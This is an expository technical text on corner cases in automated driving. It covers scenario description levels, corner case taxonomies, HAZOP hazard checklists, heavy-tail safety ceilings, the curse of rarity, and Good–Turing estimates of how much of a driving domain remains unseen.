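In *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles*, Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer (2018) proposed three levels for describing driving situations. They started from ISO 26262, the standard for hazards caused by faults in a vehicle's electrical and electronic systems. Its stages make conflicting demands on a description. Experts looking for hazards need sentences they can discuss, developers need ranges of measurable quantities, and a test needs one exact value for each quantity. The middle column shows the paper's example, and the right-hand column applies the levels to the mattress, using made-up values.

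| Level | Car and truck | Mattress |
|---|---|---|
| Functional: words | A car follows a truck in the right lane of a two-lane motorway, in a curve | A mattress lies in the lane, and a van partly hides it |
| Logical: ranges | Ranges for lane width, curve radius and the position of each vehicle, with the truck ahead of the car | Distance 20–150 m; visibility 150–600 m; hidden share 0–80% |
| Concrete: values | One value for each quantity | 62 m; 300 m; 50% |

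A logical scenario can also include a probability distribution for each range and rules that connect the ranges. For example, lane width correlates with curve radius, and an overtaking vehicle must be faster than the one it overtakes. The words available at the functional level depend on the system. Scenarios for a motorway pilot need words for the weather, which may be irrelevant for a system that parks cars in a garage.

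One logical scenario can yield any number of concrete ones. Ten values for each of the mattress's three quantities give 1,000 concrete scenarios. Menzel and colleagues used only a few quantities to keep their example readable, and note that engineers could also specify the truck's dimensions, weight and engine power. Ten quantities with ten values each give 10 billion concrete scenarios. Engineers can use combinatorial methods to pick representative values, but Menzel and colleagues observe that this approach provides no way to determine meaningful test coverage.

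Even a concrete scenario leaves much of the sensor data unspecified. According to *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021), the usual models for describing scenarios describe the surroundings objectively but don't explicitly cover what affects a machine's perception of them, such as surface materials that change radar reflections. For example, a sprung mattress and a foam one could match on every quantity in the table but reflect radar differently.

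### From pixels to scenarios

A second set of levels comes from research on camera perception. Breitenstein, Termöhlen and colleagues (2021), in *Corner Cases for Visual Perception in Automated Driving*, sort unusual cases into five levels and give examples detailed enough for someone to stage and film:

| Level | What is unusual | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario | A pattern over several images | A person steps out from behind a parked construction trailer; an open railway crossing that the training data lacked |
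| Scene | The number or place of known objects | A demonstration; a tree that a storm has blown onto the street |
| Object | An unknown object | A bear in a residential area |
| Domain | The general appearance of the world | Heavy snow; driving on the left after leaving the Channel Tunnel |
| Pixel | The values that the camera records | Dead pixels; a leaf on the windscreen; glare from a low sun |

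In Menzel and colleagues' scheme, a concrete scenario is a more detailed description of a functional one, so both can refer to the same event. Breitenstein and colleagues instead sort different cases, such as dead pixels and a demonstration, by where the unusual part lies, so cases lower in their table are not necessarily rarer. Dirt on a windscreen, for example, is at the lowest level but is far more common than a bear.

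One event can also belong to several of their levels. The mattress is an object-level case if the model has no class for mattresses, and a scene-level case if it has one but its training data only shows mattresses in other places. The fog and the dusk belong to the domain level. If the van drives on and reveals the mattress at the last moment, the event is also a scenario-level case.

*One Ontology to Rule Them All* (Bogdoll, Guneshka and Zöllner, 2022) reproduces a table in which Heidecker and colleagues extended the levels to radar and to lidar, which measures distance with laser light. The table splits the pixel level in two. The hardware level covers defects in the sensor, such as a dead pixel in a camera or a broken mirror in a lidar. The physical level covers what can go wrong with a working sensor, such as dirt on a camera lens, interference in a radar, or black cars that disappear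 from lidar data. Together they form a "sensor layer". The domain, object and scene levels form a "content layer", and the scenario level forms a "temporal layer". The sensor matters because a black car can disappear from lidar data but look ordinary in a camera image.

All of these layers describe something outside the learned model. Some of the same researchers added a "method layer" for cases where the model itself reaches its limits, for example because its training data was incomplete (Bogdoll, Breitenstein and colleagues, 2021, *Description of Corner Cases in Automated Driving*). *ExceptionDrive* (2026), a set of tests for software that plans a vehicle's path, still uses these categories, sorting corner cases by levels that run from changes in the sensor data to dangerous interactions between road users.

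### Listing a case, recognising it and handling it

A case can be difficult in three separate ways. It may be hard for developers to list the case before it happens, for the system to recognise it as unusual when it happens, or for the model to give the right output, whether or not anything has recognised the case as unusual.

Listing every case gets harder as the description gets more detailed. Abrecht and colleagues give the example of a single intersection. A description for the planning software has to include the lanes, traffic lights, signs and road users, and their combinations. A description for a camera network also has to include the illumination, the weather, and the colour and texture of everything in view. Nobody can write out all the combinations at the level of pixels.

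Some cases at Breitenstein and colleagues' pixel level are easy to list. Developers can't list every image with glare, but they can list "glare" as a category, and a camera can fail in only so many ways. Breitenstein and colleagues therefore think that developers can simulate dead pixels and train a detector on the results. They advise against this for unknown objects, because a detector trained on examples of them would learn to find only similar ones. Scenarios are also hard to collect, because there are infinitely many and recording the dangerous ones is itself dangerous.

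The format of the list also matters. Engineers sometimes describe an ODD with a Zwicky box, a table of features and their possible values, similar to the tables used for counting cells. Bogdoll and colleagues note that a Zwicky box can produce unusual combinations of values but not cases that depend on what happened earlier.

The second task, recognising a case as unusual, is the one that Breitenstein and colleagues used to order their levels. They expect the theoretical complexity of detection to increase from pixels to scenarios. This is plausible if one considers how much a detector has to take into account:

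- Dead pixels stay in the same place while the scene moves, so a detector can compare where they should have moved with where they are.
- A change of domain affects the general statistics of the image.
- To find an unknown object, a detector needs some idea of what all the known ones look like.
- To find a known object in the wrong place or in unusual numbers, it also needs to know where such objects belong and how many are normal.
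- For a scenario, no single image may be enough.

Bogdoll and colleagues illustrate the last point with three successive images of an intersection. A pedestrian is visible in the first and third images, but a turning vehicle hides him in the second. He is part of the case in the second image only if the description also draws on the first. For this reason, Breitenstein and colleagues favour detectors that predict the next image and compare it with the real one.

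Neither listing nor recognising a case guarantees that the model will handle it. This rough assessment of four cases, based on the examples and results above, shows how the three tasks come apart:

| Case | List it beforehand | Recognise it as unusual | Handle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glare from a low sun | Easy | Fairly easy | Hard with a camera alone |
| Light fog | Easy | Hard | Often easy |
| Bear in a residential area | Hard, as one of countless odd objects | Moderate | Fairly easy if "obstacle" is enough to make the car stop |
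| Person behind a construction trailer | Easy | Hard | Hard |

In the glare example, recognising the problem helps only if the vehicle can respond to it. Bogdoll and colleagues suggest that the vehicle could then rely more on lidar or radar.

### Later evidence on the order of the levels

Breitenstein and colleagues derived their order from theory rather than measurements. The experiments by Schmidt and colleagues allow a partial check, although they were not designed as one.

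Some results fit the idea that object-level cases are harder than domain-level ones. The false alarm rate was below 1 per cent for foreign roads and real bad weather, which are domain-level changes, but 17 and 26 per cent for lost objects without fog, which are object-level cases. The size of this difference means little, because one set of rates counts images and the other counts pixels, and the detectors worked in different ways.

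Other results don't fit. Light fog is also a domain-level change, yet it was much harder to recognise than a new country. At the pixel level, density estimation was reliable only for the larger white boxes. Schmidt and colleagues tested 20 box sizes and found that detection improved almost without exception as the box grew. The rank correlation between size and AUROC was 0.997, where 1 would mean that every increase in size improved detection. For 50 strengths of random noise, the correlation was 0.991. Within a single level, detection therefore ranged from failure to perfect depending on the strength of the disturbance.

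Breitenstein and colleagues' examples also raise doubts about whether object-level cases are easier to detect than scene-level ones. They place a rush-hour traffic jam at the scene level, and suggest that a detector could find such anomalies by counting the objects of each class. At the object level, they include a pedestrian who is still behind a wall, where the camera can see only the pedestrian's shadow. Counting cars seems much easier than inferring a person from a shadow.

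Schmidt and colleagues look at one image at a time, so their experiments do not test the scenario level, which is supposedly the hardest. They argue that some scenario-level cases require information from earlier images or prior knowledge, rather than recognition of something in the current image. They call these "observability" cases. Their example is the rule to drive slowly near parked cars because a child might appear.

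A fair test would need the same detector, the same measure and cases of equal strength on every level. Equal strength is hard to define, because dead pixels and bears have no common scale. The order of the levels is probably best understood as a guide to how much information a detector needs. How easy a case is to recognise depends at least as much on its size, contrast and duration as on its level.

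### Rare but easy, common but hard

Abrecht and colleagues write that not every rare case is difficult, even if it never occurred during development. Rarity can still make a case harder, since a detector usually learns less about a class that appears only a few times in its training data.

A model can handle an unseen case when the features it has learned still apply. A car in a colour that nobody has ever recorded still has the usual wheels, windows and outline. Breitenstein and colleagues class joining a motorway as "novel" when the training data contained lane changes and turns but no slip roads, but they do not consider it especially dangerous. Developers who search their recordings for rare examples can therefore end up with many that the model already gets right.

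How hard a case is for a model depends on how close it lies to a decision boundary, the line at which the output changes from one class to another. *Corner cases in machine learning processes*, an article about corner cases that arise from the model itself, illustrates this with German and Scandinavian signs for a 30 km/h speed limit and for no overtaking. A Scandinavian sign may look foreign to a German driver and still lie well on the correct side of the boundary, while dirt or a bad angle may put a common German sign so close to the boundary that a small change is enough to cause an error.

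Some cases are common and remain hard. Abrecht and colleagues give the example of a pedestrian who is almost entirely behind something else, and say that a single type of sensor can't necessarily learn to detect such cases. Parked cars hide people in every town, so the problem here isn't a lack of examples. The image may simply not contain enough information. Suppose that only a narrow strip of the person is visible, and that it looks exactly like a strip of a post. If 30 per cent of such strips belong to pedestrians and 70 per cent to posts, a detector that has to choose from the strip alone will be wrong at least 30 per cent of the time. More generally, if the share of pedestrians is p, the error rate can't fall below

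min(p, 1 − p),

however many examples the developers collect. In this example, the detector with the fewest errors always chooses "post" and misses every pedestrian. Another sensor, an earlier image or a lower speed can help, but more images of the same kind can't.

Describing a case at a higher level can also reveal an error that isn't visible at a lower one. *Corner cases in machine learning processes* shows a taxi with an advertisement picturing a person, and the model wrongly classifies the picture as a person. Viewed alone, that patch of the image is neither rare nor difficult, and "person" is a reasonable answer. The answer becomes wrong only when the description includes the taxi. More pictures of people would probably not help, because the model already recognises the printed person very well.

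### How rare was the mattress?

After an accident, people may ask how rare the case was. For the mattress, the illustrative answers range from 1 in 1,000 trips to 1 in 500 million, depending on how the case is described, and both figures are correct. Philosophers of probability call this the reference-class problem. A single event belongs to many classes, each with its own frequency. Nothing about the event determines which class to use, so a case has a frequency only under a particular description.

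People can easily choose the level of description that serves their interests. A manufacturer could say that its car met a mattress at dusk, in fog, behind a van, and that nobody could have foreseen this combination. A critic could reply that the car failed to stop for an obstacle in its lane, and that such obstacles are common.

Claims about coverage have the same weakness. Suppose a developer claims to have recorded every case that occurs at least once in 100,000 trips. Under the descriptions in the first table, those cases include mattresses but not the mattress in the fog. If the developer describes cases by their exact pixels, no case is that common, and the claim is true even of an empty data set. Finer descriptions also leave more of the domain unseen, so a coverage figure is meaningful only with the list of attributes and values used to calculate it.

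No level is right for every purpose, but there is a sensible rule for estimating failures. Engineers should add detail as long as it changes the probability that the model fails, and stop when it no longer does. Suppose a detector misses 2 per cent of mattresses overall. If it misses 1 per cent by day and 11 per cent at dusk, and a tenth of the mattresses appear at dusk, the average is

0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 11% = 2%.

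The description should include dusk because the average failure rate doesn't show the large difference between dusk and other times. If the failure rate is 2 per cent for both striped and plain mattresses, the description can leave out the pattern.

The rule is hard to apply to the cases where it matters most. A million trips contain about 20 mattresses, two of them at dusk. Even if the detector misses 11 per cent of mattresses at dusk, there is a 79 per cent chance that it finds both, and the engineers would then see no reason to treat dusk separately. They could stage more examples at dusk, but they would need a reason to suspect dusk rather than another attribute. Otherwise they have to group mattresses with other obstacles and assume, perhaps wrongly, that the model treats them alike.

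### Are the levels only labels?

A sceptic could object that none of this affects the vehicle, because the network receives the same pixels and produces the same output whatever labels the engineers use. The labels also seem arbitrary, because one mattress can have several. This fits Schmidt and colleagues' objection to defining corner cases by example. Even the difference between a "risky" scenario and an "anomalous" one depends on whether something similar occurred in training, which nobody can determine by watching the scene.

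The objection is right about the network, because a new description doesn't make a fixed input easier for a fixed model to predict. But the description affects what developers have to do. A detector that receives one image at a time can't recognise the pedestrian behind the turning vehicle, however good it is, so developers have to give it a sequence of images. They also need different labels. Breitenstein and colleagues recommend labelling each pixel to mark unknown objects, each object to mark those in the wrong place, and spans of time to mark scenarios.

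Cases at different levels also need different tools. *One Ontology to Rule Them All* describes scenarios in a machine-readable form and converts them into files for a driving simulator. These descriptions can specify vehicles, people, weather and the order of events. Dead pixels and overexposure are not part of the simulated world, so separate scripts have to add them during the simulation. A team that put all its difficult cases into one undivided list would discover that they need different tools only when it tried to build them.

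Schmidt and colleagues are still right that a case's level does not show what a particular data set contains. "Object level" applies to a bear whether the training data contains no bears or 10,000. Developers could collect at least one example for every level and still have very little coverage. Breitenstein and colleagues list 28 example situations, and a team could stage and film them all. The team's data would then contain a bear in a residential area, but perhaps no moose, escaped horse or mattress.

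## Why can rare cases not be listed in advance?

A team that has filmed a bear but no moose can add the moose to its list, and then the escaped horse and the mattress. Many engineers think that on an open road such a list will never be complete. Czarnecki (2026), in *Systematizing the Unusual*, writes that nobody can anticipate every road hazard in advance, and Abrecht and colleagues consider it practically impossible to determine every relevant property of the world. Neither work offers a proof. The claim rests on five premises, some much stronger than others:

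- Conditions combine in more ways than any data set can contain.
- Nobody knows all the attributes that matter.
- People have no words for most of the differences between one sensor input and another.
- The world changes after people write the list.
- The tail is heavy, so the cases missing from the list are together too probable to ignore.

If any of the first four is true, a list will leave cases out. The heavy tail would make those omissions matter. A list could omit a million kinds of case and still be good enough if all of them together occurred once in a trillion trips.

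### Combinations of ordinary things

Ten attributes with five values each give nearly ten million combinations. This number alone doesn't rule out a useful list, because developers can omit any combination whose parts the system handles correctly whenever they occur together.

The premise is stronger when a combination of familiar objects changes what the vehicle should do. Koopman's *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* gives the example of a person touching a pole with a stop sign on it. If the person is a pedestrian resting a hand on a pole fixed in the ground, the vehicle should stop, let the pedestrian cross and drive on. If the person is a construction worker holding the pole, the vehicle should wait until the worker turns the sign round to "slow". A stop sign might also be printed on a student's T-shirt. Any reasonable training set contains people, poles and stop signs, but a system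 that recognises all three can still do the wrong thing.

Koopman, a specialist in self-driving car safety, concludes that the number of edge cases is infinite for practical purposes. This is partly because he counts any mistake as an edge case unless an equipment defect caused it, so every new kind of error adds to the total. His definition would even include an ordinary stop sign that a network misses because of an adversarial patch. Koopman doesn't estimate how many combinations change the right action. The number is probably very large, but it must be a small share of all combinations.

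### What experts found when they tried

Serious attempts to list the relevant attributes provide the best evidence that people don't know them all. *CV-HAZOP* (Zendel, Murschitz and colleagues, 2015) adapted hazard and operability analysis (HAZOP), a method that safety engineers use for chemical plants. In a HAZOP, analysts divide a system into parts and describe each part by its parameters. They then apply guide words such as "more", "less" or "reverse" to every parameter and ask what could go wrong.

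Zendel and colleagues treated computer vision as a flow of information from light sources, through air and past objects, to a camera and an algorithm. They described this flow with 52 parameters and applied 17 guide words to each, which gave 884 combinations. For example, "no" applied to an object's texture gives a blank surface, where a stereo camera can't find matching points between its two images. "Where else" applied to the aperture gives a reflection inside the lens that the algorithm might mistake for an object.

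Zendel, Murschitz and Humenberger report that nine experts took a year to work through the combinations. Some combinations had several meanings and others had none, and the experts produced a checklist of 947 entries. The researchers wanted an exhaustive checklist, but they describe the published one as "not considered final" and invite additions. By 2023, it had more than 1,000 entries (Zendel, *Test data for dependable computer vision applications*, 2023).

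The checklist is useful even if it is incomplete. Six experts judged 289 of the entries relevant to stereo vision and looked for them in three well-known test sets. They found 34, 57 and 76 of them, so even the set with the most, made up of street scenes, contained only about a quarter. The researchers then ran six stereo algorithms on the images. The algorithms' error rates were 1.05 to 2.23 times as high in the areas the experts had marked as hazardous as in the whole images. The listed hazards are therefore difficult for the algorithms, but this test can't measure how many others the experts missed.

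Koopman and Fratrik's *How Many Operational Design Domains, Objects, and Events?* (2019) draws on their experience with a variety of autonomous vehicle projects to list 50 broad entries in four groups: the operational domain, objects and events, the vehicle's manoeuvres, and faults. Examples in the entries include blue stop signs, funeral processions, low-flying aircraft and insects smashed on a sensor, and one entry is incomplete training data. Choosing one entry from each group gives 11,424 combinations, and dividing entries into specific values would give more. Koopman and Fratrik warn against dismissing combinations as unlikely, because in a large fleet unlikely things often happen to some vehicle. They offer the list as a starting point and don't expect it to be complete.

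Czarnecki's catalogue is newer and gives the clearest evidence of what experts overlook. With help from the language models GPT-4 and GPT-5, he first listed about 100 hazardous conditions by applying guide words such as "unsecured", "illegal" and "exploding" to the elements of a road environment. He then searched the internet for recordings of these conditions, mostly from dashboard cameras, and kept finding ones he hadn't listed. The catalogue now has 347 conditions, more than two thirds of which came from recordings. Some sound far-fetched but do occur, such as exploding manholes, for which New York City's fire department had nearly 4,000 dispatches between 2009 and 2018.

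The count depends on how finely Czarnecki divides the hazards. The catalogue has many subclasses of foreign objects, and splitting one class into ten adds nine entries without any new discovery. A longer first pass might also have found more of the listed hazards. Most importantly, the totals don't show whether new hazards are being found less often. If the latest hundred recordings had added nothing new, the catalogue might be nearly complete for the kinds of event that people film. Czarnecki, however, expects it to remain open-ended.

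Developers can also overlook an ordinary attribute. Koopman's team tested a perception system that had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training data contained neither rain nor construction zones. The developers could have listed both conditions without thinking of clothing colour as an attribute.

### Images without names

There are far too many possible images to list. Zendel and colleagues calculate that a small greyscale image of 640 by 480 pixels can take 256^(640 × 480) forms, or about 10^739,811. They would like to group images into classes and test one representative of each, but they ask how anyone could mathematically define the set of all images that show a tree.

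The number of possible images makes the problem look larger than it is, because almost all of them are noise that no camera would record. Developers mainly need to list the causes of difficult images, and many of these causes have names. The HAZOP checklist includes lamps that flicker at 50 Hz and textures that repeat at regular intervals, although nobody could list every image they produce.

The names people choose do not fully cover the features a network learns for itself. According to Abrecht and colleagues, these features are mostly counterintuitive to humans, especially when the input is pixels. A network may therefore react to a difference that no expert would think of naming. Without a vocabulary for such differences, people cannot list every input, and it is doubtful that they could list every cause.

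### A world that changes

Electric scooters arrived after developers had recorded many of their data sets. Abrecht and colleagues mention other changes on different time scales, such as the seasons, the ageing of sensors, and new fashions. Engineers can list the seasons and sensor ageing in advance because both follow known patterns, but they could not collect images of electric scooters before the scooters existed.

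Developers could, however, have included "an unfamiliar kind of small vehicle" on their list. A detailed list therefore goes out of date as things change, while a more abstract one may not. Developers can also update the list, although their vehicles may encounter something new before the update arrives.

Which cases are rare also depends on the place. Czarnecki notes that people riding on the roofs of cars and vans may be relatively common in parts of South-East Asia and Africa but are an edge case in North America and Europe. Koopman adds local customs and events, such as road closures for foot races and the chaos outside schools on the first day of term. A list of rare cases that is nearly complete for one city could therefore have obvious gaps in another.

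### Light and heavy tails

Whether the omissions matter depends on how quickly the probabilities fall. Suppose engineers could rank every kind of surprise from the most to the least common and list the first n. The share of surprises missing from the list might follow one of these two formulas:

exponential: S(n) = 2^(−n/10)

power law: S(n) = 10 / (10 + n)

In both cases, the ten most common kinds account for half of all surprises. After that, the two diverge:

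| Kinds on the list | Share missing, exponential | Share missing, power law |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 50% |
| 20 | 25% | 33% |
| 50 | 3% | 17% |
| 100 | 0.1% | 9% |
| 1,000 | practically 0 | 1% |
| 10,000 | practically 0 | 0.1% |

With the exponential, a list of 100 kinds misses 1 surprise in 1,000. With the power law, the engineers need about 10,000 entries to miss as few. The kinds after the thousandth together account for 1 per cent of surprises, even though the thousandth kind alone accounts for only about 1 in 100,000.

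The power law has a heavy tail, which means that the probability of a quantity X exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential as x increases. Formally, e^(sx) × P(X > x) grows without limit as x increases, for every positive s. In the table, X is the rank of a surprise.

### The heavy tail safety ceiling

Developers can find surprises they didn't anticipate by driving until the system fails, fixing the cause and driving on. Koopman argued in 2018 that this process may stall before the vehicle is safe enough, and called the limit the heavy tail safety ceiling. *Software Risk and Autonomy*, a talk Koopman gave at a NASA workshop in 2018, illustrates the limit with two imaginary worlds. In both, a vehicle initially meets an unsafe surprise once every million miles, and its developers test it for a billion miles, which Koopman estimates is about 25 round trips on every road in the world.

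| | 100 kinds of surprise | 100,000 kinds of surprise |
|---|---|---|
| Miles between surprises of one particular kind | 100 million | 100 billion |
| Kinds that occur during the test | Practically all, about 10 times each | About 1% |
| Miles between surprises after the repairs | With luck, no surprises remain | 1.01 million |

In the world with 100,000 kinds, the developers fix about 1,000 different problems, but the vehicle is hardly any safer. If they continue, the rate of surprises falls in proportion to e^(−m/100 billion), where m is the number of test miles. They would have to drive about 69 billion miles to halve the rate.

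Neither world has a heavy tail, because all kinds of surprise are equally common and their number is finite. The process stalls because there are so many kinds and each is so rare. With the power law from the previous table, fixing the ten most common kinds would halve the rate of surprises, but the next halving would take 20 more repairs, and the one after that 40. With the exponential, every halving would take ten. The rate keeps falling in both cases, so the ceiling depends on how many repairs developers can practically make.

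The calculation also assumes that every repair works and causes no new errors. Koopman has since questioned this assumption, because retraining a network on a case doesn't always fix its behaviour.

None of these figures comes from a measurement. Koopman's numbers are assumptions, and his slide on this is titled "Heavy Tail Distribution(?)". Abrecht and colleagues call heavy tails a particular challenge for coverage but don't measure one. Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, draw the tail as an illustrative curve. They also cite a rate of about two disengagements per 100,000 miles for test vehicles in California, where a disengagement means that the automated system stops driving. The same rate could result from 100 kinds of cause or from 100,000, so we can't infer the tail's shape from it.

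*The Fundamentals of Heavy-tails*, a tutorial on the mathematics, explains that many kinds of processes produce heavy tails. It also attributes most of the controversy about them to bad statistics. A heavy tail in driving is therefore plausible, but the tutorial doesn't establish that there is one.

Repeats would help show whether the tail is heavy. A thousand surprises would include about ten of each kind in Koopman's first world and almost no repeats in his second. But the number of repeats again depends on the level of description. If engineers describe each surprise in great detail, few will count as repeats, and any tail will look heavy.

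In *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), Koopman writes that a heavy tail "could make it impossible" to achieve acceptable safety only by driving vehicles and fixing failures as they occur. He wants vehicles that can cope with novel situations and detect when they encounter something unexpected.

### The curse of rarity

A rare case can still be easy to list. Koopman compares training data with a million tickets for Powerball, an American lottery with odds of 1 in 292 million for the grand prize. Those tickets will almost certainly not include the most important outcome, the grand prize. Anyone can still list it without seeing a winner because the lottery publishes its prizes, but there is no such list of everything that can happen on the road.

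Even with a complete list of rare cases, it would be hard to train a model on events this rare. Liu and Feng call this the curse of rarity. They contrast it with the better-known curse of dimensionality, in which the data needed rises steeply as the number of variables grows.

The curse of rarity concerns how much each example contributes to learning. During training, the algorithm estimates a gradient, the direction in which to adjust the model, by averaging over n examples:

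μ₁ = (1/n) Σ Xᵢ,

where Xᵢ is the gradient for example i. Suppose only a small share ρ of the examples are critical, such as crashes and near misses, and the gradients for all the others average out to zero. The ordinary examples then add noise but no useful information. Let μ₂ be the same average with every ordinary gradient set to zero. Both have the same expected value, but Liu and Feng prove that

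Var(μ₁) ≥ Var(μ₂) / ρ,

provided that the squared gradients are as large on average for ordinary examples as for critical ones. If one example in a million is critical, the variance is at least a million times as large.

Suppose, to use less extreme numbers, that 1 example in 1,000 is critical and has a gradient of +1, while each ordinary example has a gradient of +1 or −1 with equal probability. A million examples include about 1,000 critical ones, which add about +1,000 to the sum. The ordinary ones typically leave a remainder of about 1,000 in either direction after partly cancelling out, so the total has the wrong sign about one time in six. If the algorithm counted only the critical examples, the typical error would be about 32.

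The condition on squared gradients is most likely to hold early in training, when the network's parameters are still random. Later, the model gets most ordinary scenes right, so their gradients shrink. If they shrank to zero, the extra noise would disappear, but the model would still learn about critical events from only one example in a thousand, or a million.

Both curses apply to driving, and each limits the remedies for the other. Deep learning can handle problems with very many variables, but it works poorly when the important examples are rare. Specialized simulation methods can estimate the probability of rare events, but most work only for short scenarios with few road users. Liu and Feng note that image-recognition research on unbalanced data typically uses about 100 common examples for each rare one, whereas the ratio for safety-critical driving may be a million to one.

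Training only on critical events, an obvious remedy, requires someone to define and find them first. Liu and Feng warn that crashes alone aren't enough, because the model also has to learn from near misses in which the vehicle did the right thing. Even the first part of a crash recording may be entirely ordinary.

### Where a list can be complete

The argument against lists applies to open environments, and engineers can sometimes restrict a system to a closed one. Koopman and Fratrik point out that many vehicles won't have to deal with every entry on the pair's list if the domain is limited. Developers can either make the system handle each combination of conditions or declare that combination outside the domain.

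Excluding a condition from the ODD helps only if something keeps that condition away or the system can recognise it and respond safely. A shuttle operator can suspend service when it snows, and a vehicle that stays within a fenced site at low speed may never meet a lorry or a cyclist. Exclusion works much less well for other people's behaviour. Even if the ODD excludes mattresses on the road, one can still fall off a car in front of the shuttle.

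Cases can also be listed in advance if the learned model receives only a small, fixed set of numbers. The collision-avoidance networks that Stefani and colleagues studied receive a few numbers instead of camera images. The three parameters checked for the climb network are each divided into 100 ranges, which gives a million combinations, and a computer can go through them all. An unfamiliar aircraft adds no combinations, because the network receives only its position and movement.

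Liu and Feng nevertheless name aircraft collision avoidance as another system that is difficult to verify because dangerous events are rare. Both views can be true because engineers can list every state at one moment, but an encounter is a long sequence of states, and dangerous sequences are rare among the vast number of possible ones. The list also covers only the network's inputs, so it omits an aircraft that the sensors fail to detect, or a parameter that the engineers left out, such as air temperature in the earlier takeoff example.

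On public roads, the most promising approach is to list broad classes of hazards instead of individual cases. Czarnecki recommends identifying these classes and building systems that can handle representative cases from each. A finite list of classes can easily be complete, because a class such as "anything else in the lane" covers whatever the others miss.

A broad class is useful if the same response is safe for all its members. A vehicle doesn't need to distinguish a moose from a mattress if it should stop for both. But it shouldn't brake hard for falling leaves, a dust cloud or a bouncing drink can, which Koopman and Fratrik list as possible false alarms. Koopman's two stop signs are also in one broad class but require different responses. Engineers then have to divide the class, and each division brings back the problem of naming every case that matters. Even with a complete list of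 classes, the model may not recognise unfamiliar members of a class.

Robotaxi companies rely on remote assistants for some of the cases that nobody listed. When the vehicle is unsure, it contacts an assistant, who can interpret the scene and help it decide what to do. Koopman sees this as the industry's tacit admission that it can't train for every edge case. He expects robotaxis to need such help for a long time, except under very restricted conditions. Remote assistance doesn't require a list of cases, but the vehicle has to detect that it needs help, and learned models tend to be overconfident in the very situations where they need it.

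## How much of the domain stays unseen?

Developers can estimate the total probability of the cases they have never recorded, called the unseen mass, from the number of repeats in their data, even though they can't list those cases. If nearly every example is the only one of its kind, the next one will probably be of a new kind too.

The Good–Turing estimate turns this idea into a number. I. J. Good published it in 1953, and it also bears the name of Alan Turing. Ecologists use it to judge how many of the animals they have yet to catch belong to species missing from their sample. If n drives include f₁ cells that occur exactly once, then

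unseen mass ≈ f₁ / n.

To see why it works, take one drive out of the sample and check whether its cell occurs in any of the others. If it doesn't, that drive would have been new to someone who had only the rest. Now do the same for each drive in turn. The drives that would have been new are exactly those whose cell occurs once, so their share is f₁/n. Each removed drive stands in for a future one, because both come from the same distribution. Mossel and Ohannessian (2015), in *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass*, express this as

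E[f₁/n] = Σ p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ = E[Mₙ₋₁],

where p is the probability of a cell and Mₙ₋₁ is the unseen mass after n − 1 drives. The average estimate is therefore correct for a sample with one drive fewer. For the full sample it is slightly too high, by at most 1/n.

Suppose a developer has 100,000 drives, and 400 cells contain exactly one of them. The unseen mass is about 0.4 per cent, so roughly one future drive in 250 will fall into a cell without data. The developer can estimate this without knowing how many cells exist. Methods such as the one in *Tree-Based Scenario Classification* (2023) can list combinations of features that could occur but are missing from the recordings. The length of such a list is a poor guide to the unseen mass, because a thousand missing combinations might together occur on one drive in ten or one in ten million.

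If the developer divides the same drives into finer cells, perhaps 20,000 cells will contain only one drive each. The estimate is then 20 per cent, although only the level of description has changed.

### How accurate is the estimate?

Rajaraman, Thangaraj and Suresh (2017), in *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation*, calculated the error for independent drives. If f₂ is the number of cells seen exactly twice, the mean squared error is approximately the expected value of

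(1/n) × [2f₂/n + (f₁/n)(1 − f₁/n)].

For the least favourable distribution, the squared error of the estimate lies between 0.608/n and 0.618/n, where n is the number of drives. The lower figure comes from a domain of equally common cells, with about 1.17 cells for every drive. The typical error is the square root of the squared error, which for 10,000 drives is at most about 0.8 percentage points.

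Most samples have a smaller error than this. If the developer with 400 cells seen once in 100,000 drives also has 150 cells seen twice, the typical error is about 0.03 percentage points, so the figure of 0.4 per cent is fairly reliable.

Safety may require an unseen mass of no more than one in a million, and 0.8 percentage points is nearly 8,000 times as much. With 10,000 drives, the smallest estimate above zero is 1 in 10,000. If every cell in the sample occurs at least twice, the estimate is zero, but this doesn't mean that the sample covers the whole domain. To measure an unseen mass of one in a million to within about 15 per cent, developers would need around 100 cells that occur only once, and therefore about 100 million drives.

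A better formula can't reduce this error much. *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (2024) compares newer estimators with Good–Turing on bias and squared error. But Rajaraman and colleagues prove that, for a large sample of n drives, every estimator has a worst-case squared error of at least about 0.25/n. With 10,000 drives, this bound corresponds to a typical error of about 0.5 percentage points.

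Developers who want a guaranteed limit on the error, not just a typical error, need even more data. Rajaraman and colleagues cite a bound from 2000 that holds at any chosen confidence level. With 10,000 drives, the bound at 95 per cent confidence is 79 percentage points, too large to be useful. Later work has tightened such bounds.

### Why no method works for every distribution

An error of 0.8 percentage points hardly matters if a fifth of the domain is unseen, but it makes an estimate of one in a million useless. Safety engineers therefore need an error that is small relative to the true value. Mossel and Ohannessian proved that no method can achieve any desired relative accuracy for every distribution, even with unlimited data.

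Their proof constructs two domains that can produce the same sample. Both start with a cell of probability 1/2, followed by pairs of increasingly rare cells. The first pair has a total probability of 1/4, the next 1/8, and so on. In each pair, one cell gets a quarter of the pair's probability and the other gets three quarters, but the developers don't know which is which.

Now suppose a sample contains every cell up to the first member of some pair, but neither the second member nor anything rarer. Let T be the probability of the whole pair. All the rarer pairs together also have probability T, because each has half the probability of the one before. The unseen mass is then

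- 1.75T if the missing member has three quarters of its pair's probability
- 1.25T if it has one quarter.

The recordings are identical in both domains, so any method must give the same estimate for both. The true values are in the ratio 7 to 5, so in one of the domains the estimate is wrong by at least a sixth of the true value.

Mossel and Ohannessian show that, at a suitable sample size, this misleading sample has a probability of at least 0.0002, no matter how rare the pair is. For each pair in turn, they then choose the split that makes the method fail. This produces a single domain where the method keeps failing as the sample grows.

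The theorem guarantees only a relative error of more than 1 in 10,000 with a probability of more than 1 in 10,000, though Mossel and Ohannessian say they made little effort to improve these constants. An estimate may therefore be good most of the time, but nobody can guarantee its relative accuracy without assuming something about the distribution. A strong enough assumption makes the problem solvable. For example, if developers somehow know that each cell is a fixed fraction as common as the one before, they can estimate that fraction from the data and calculate the rest.

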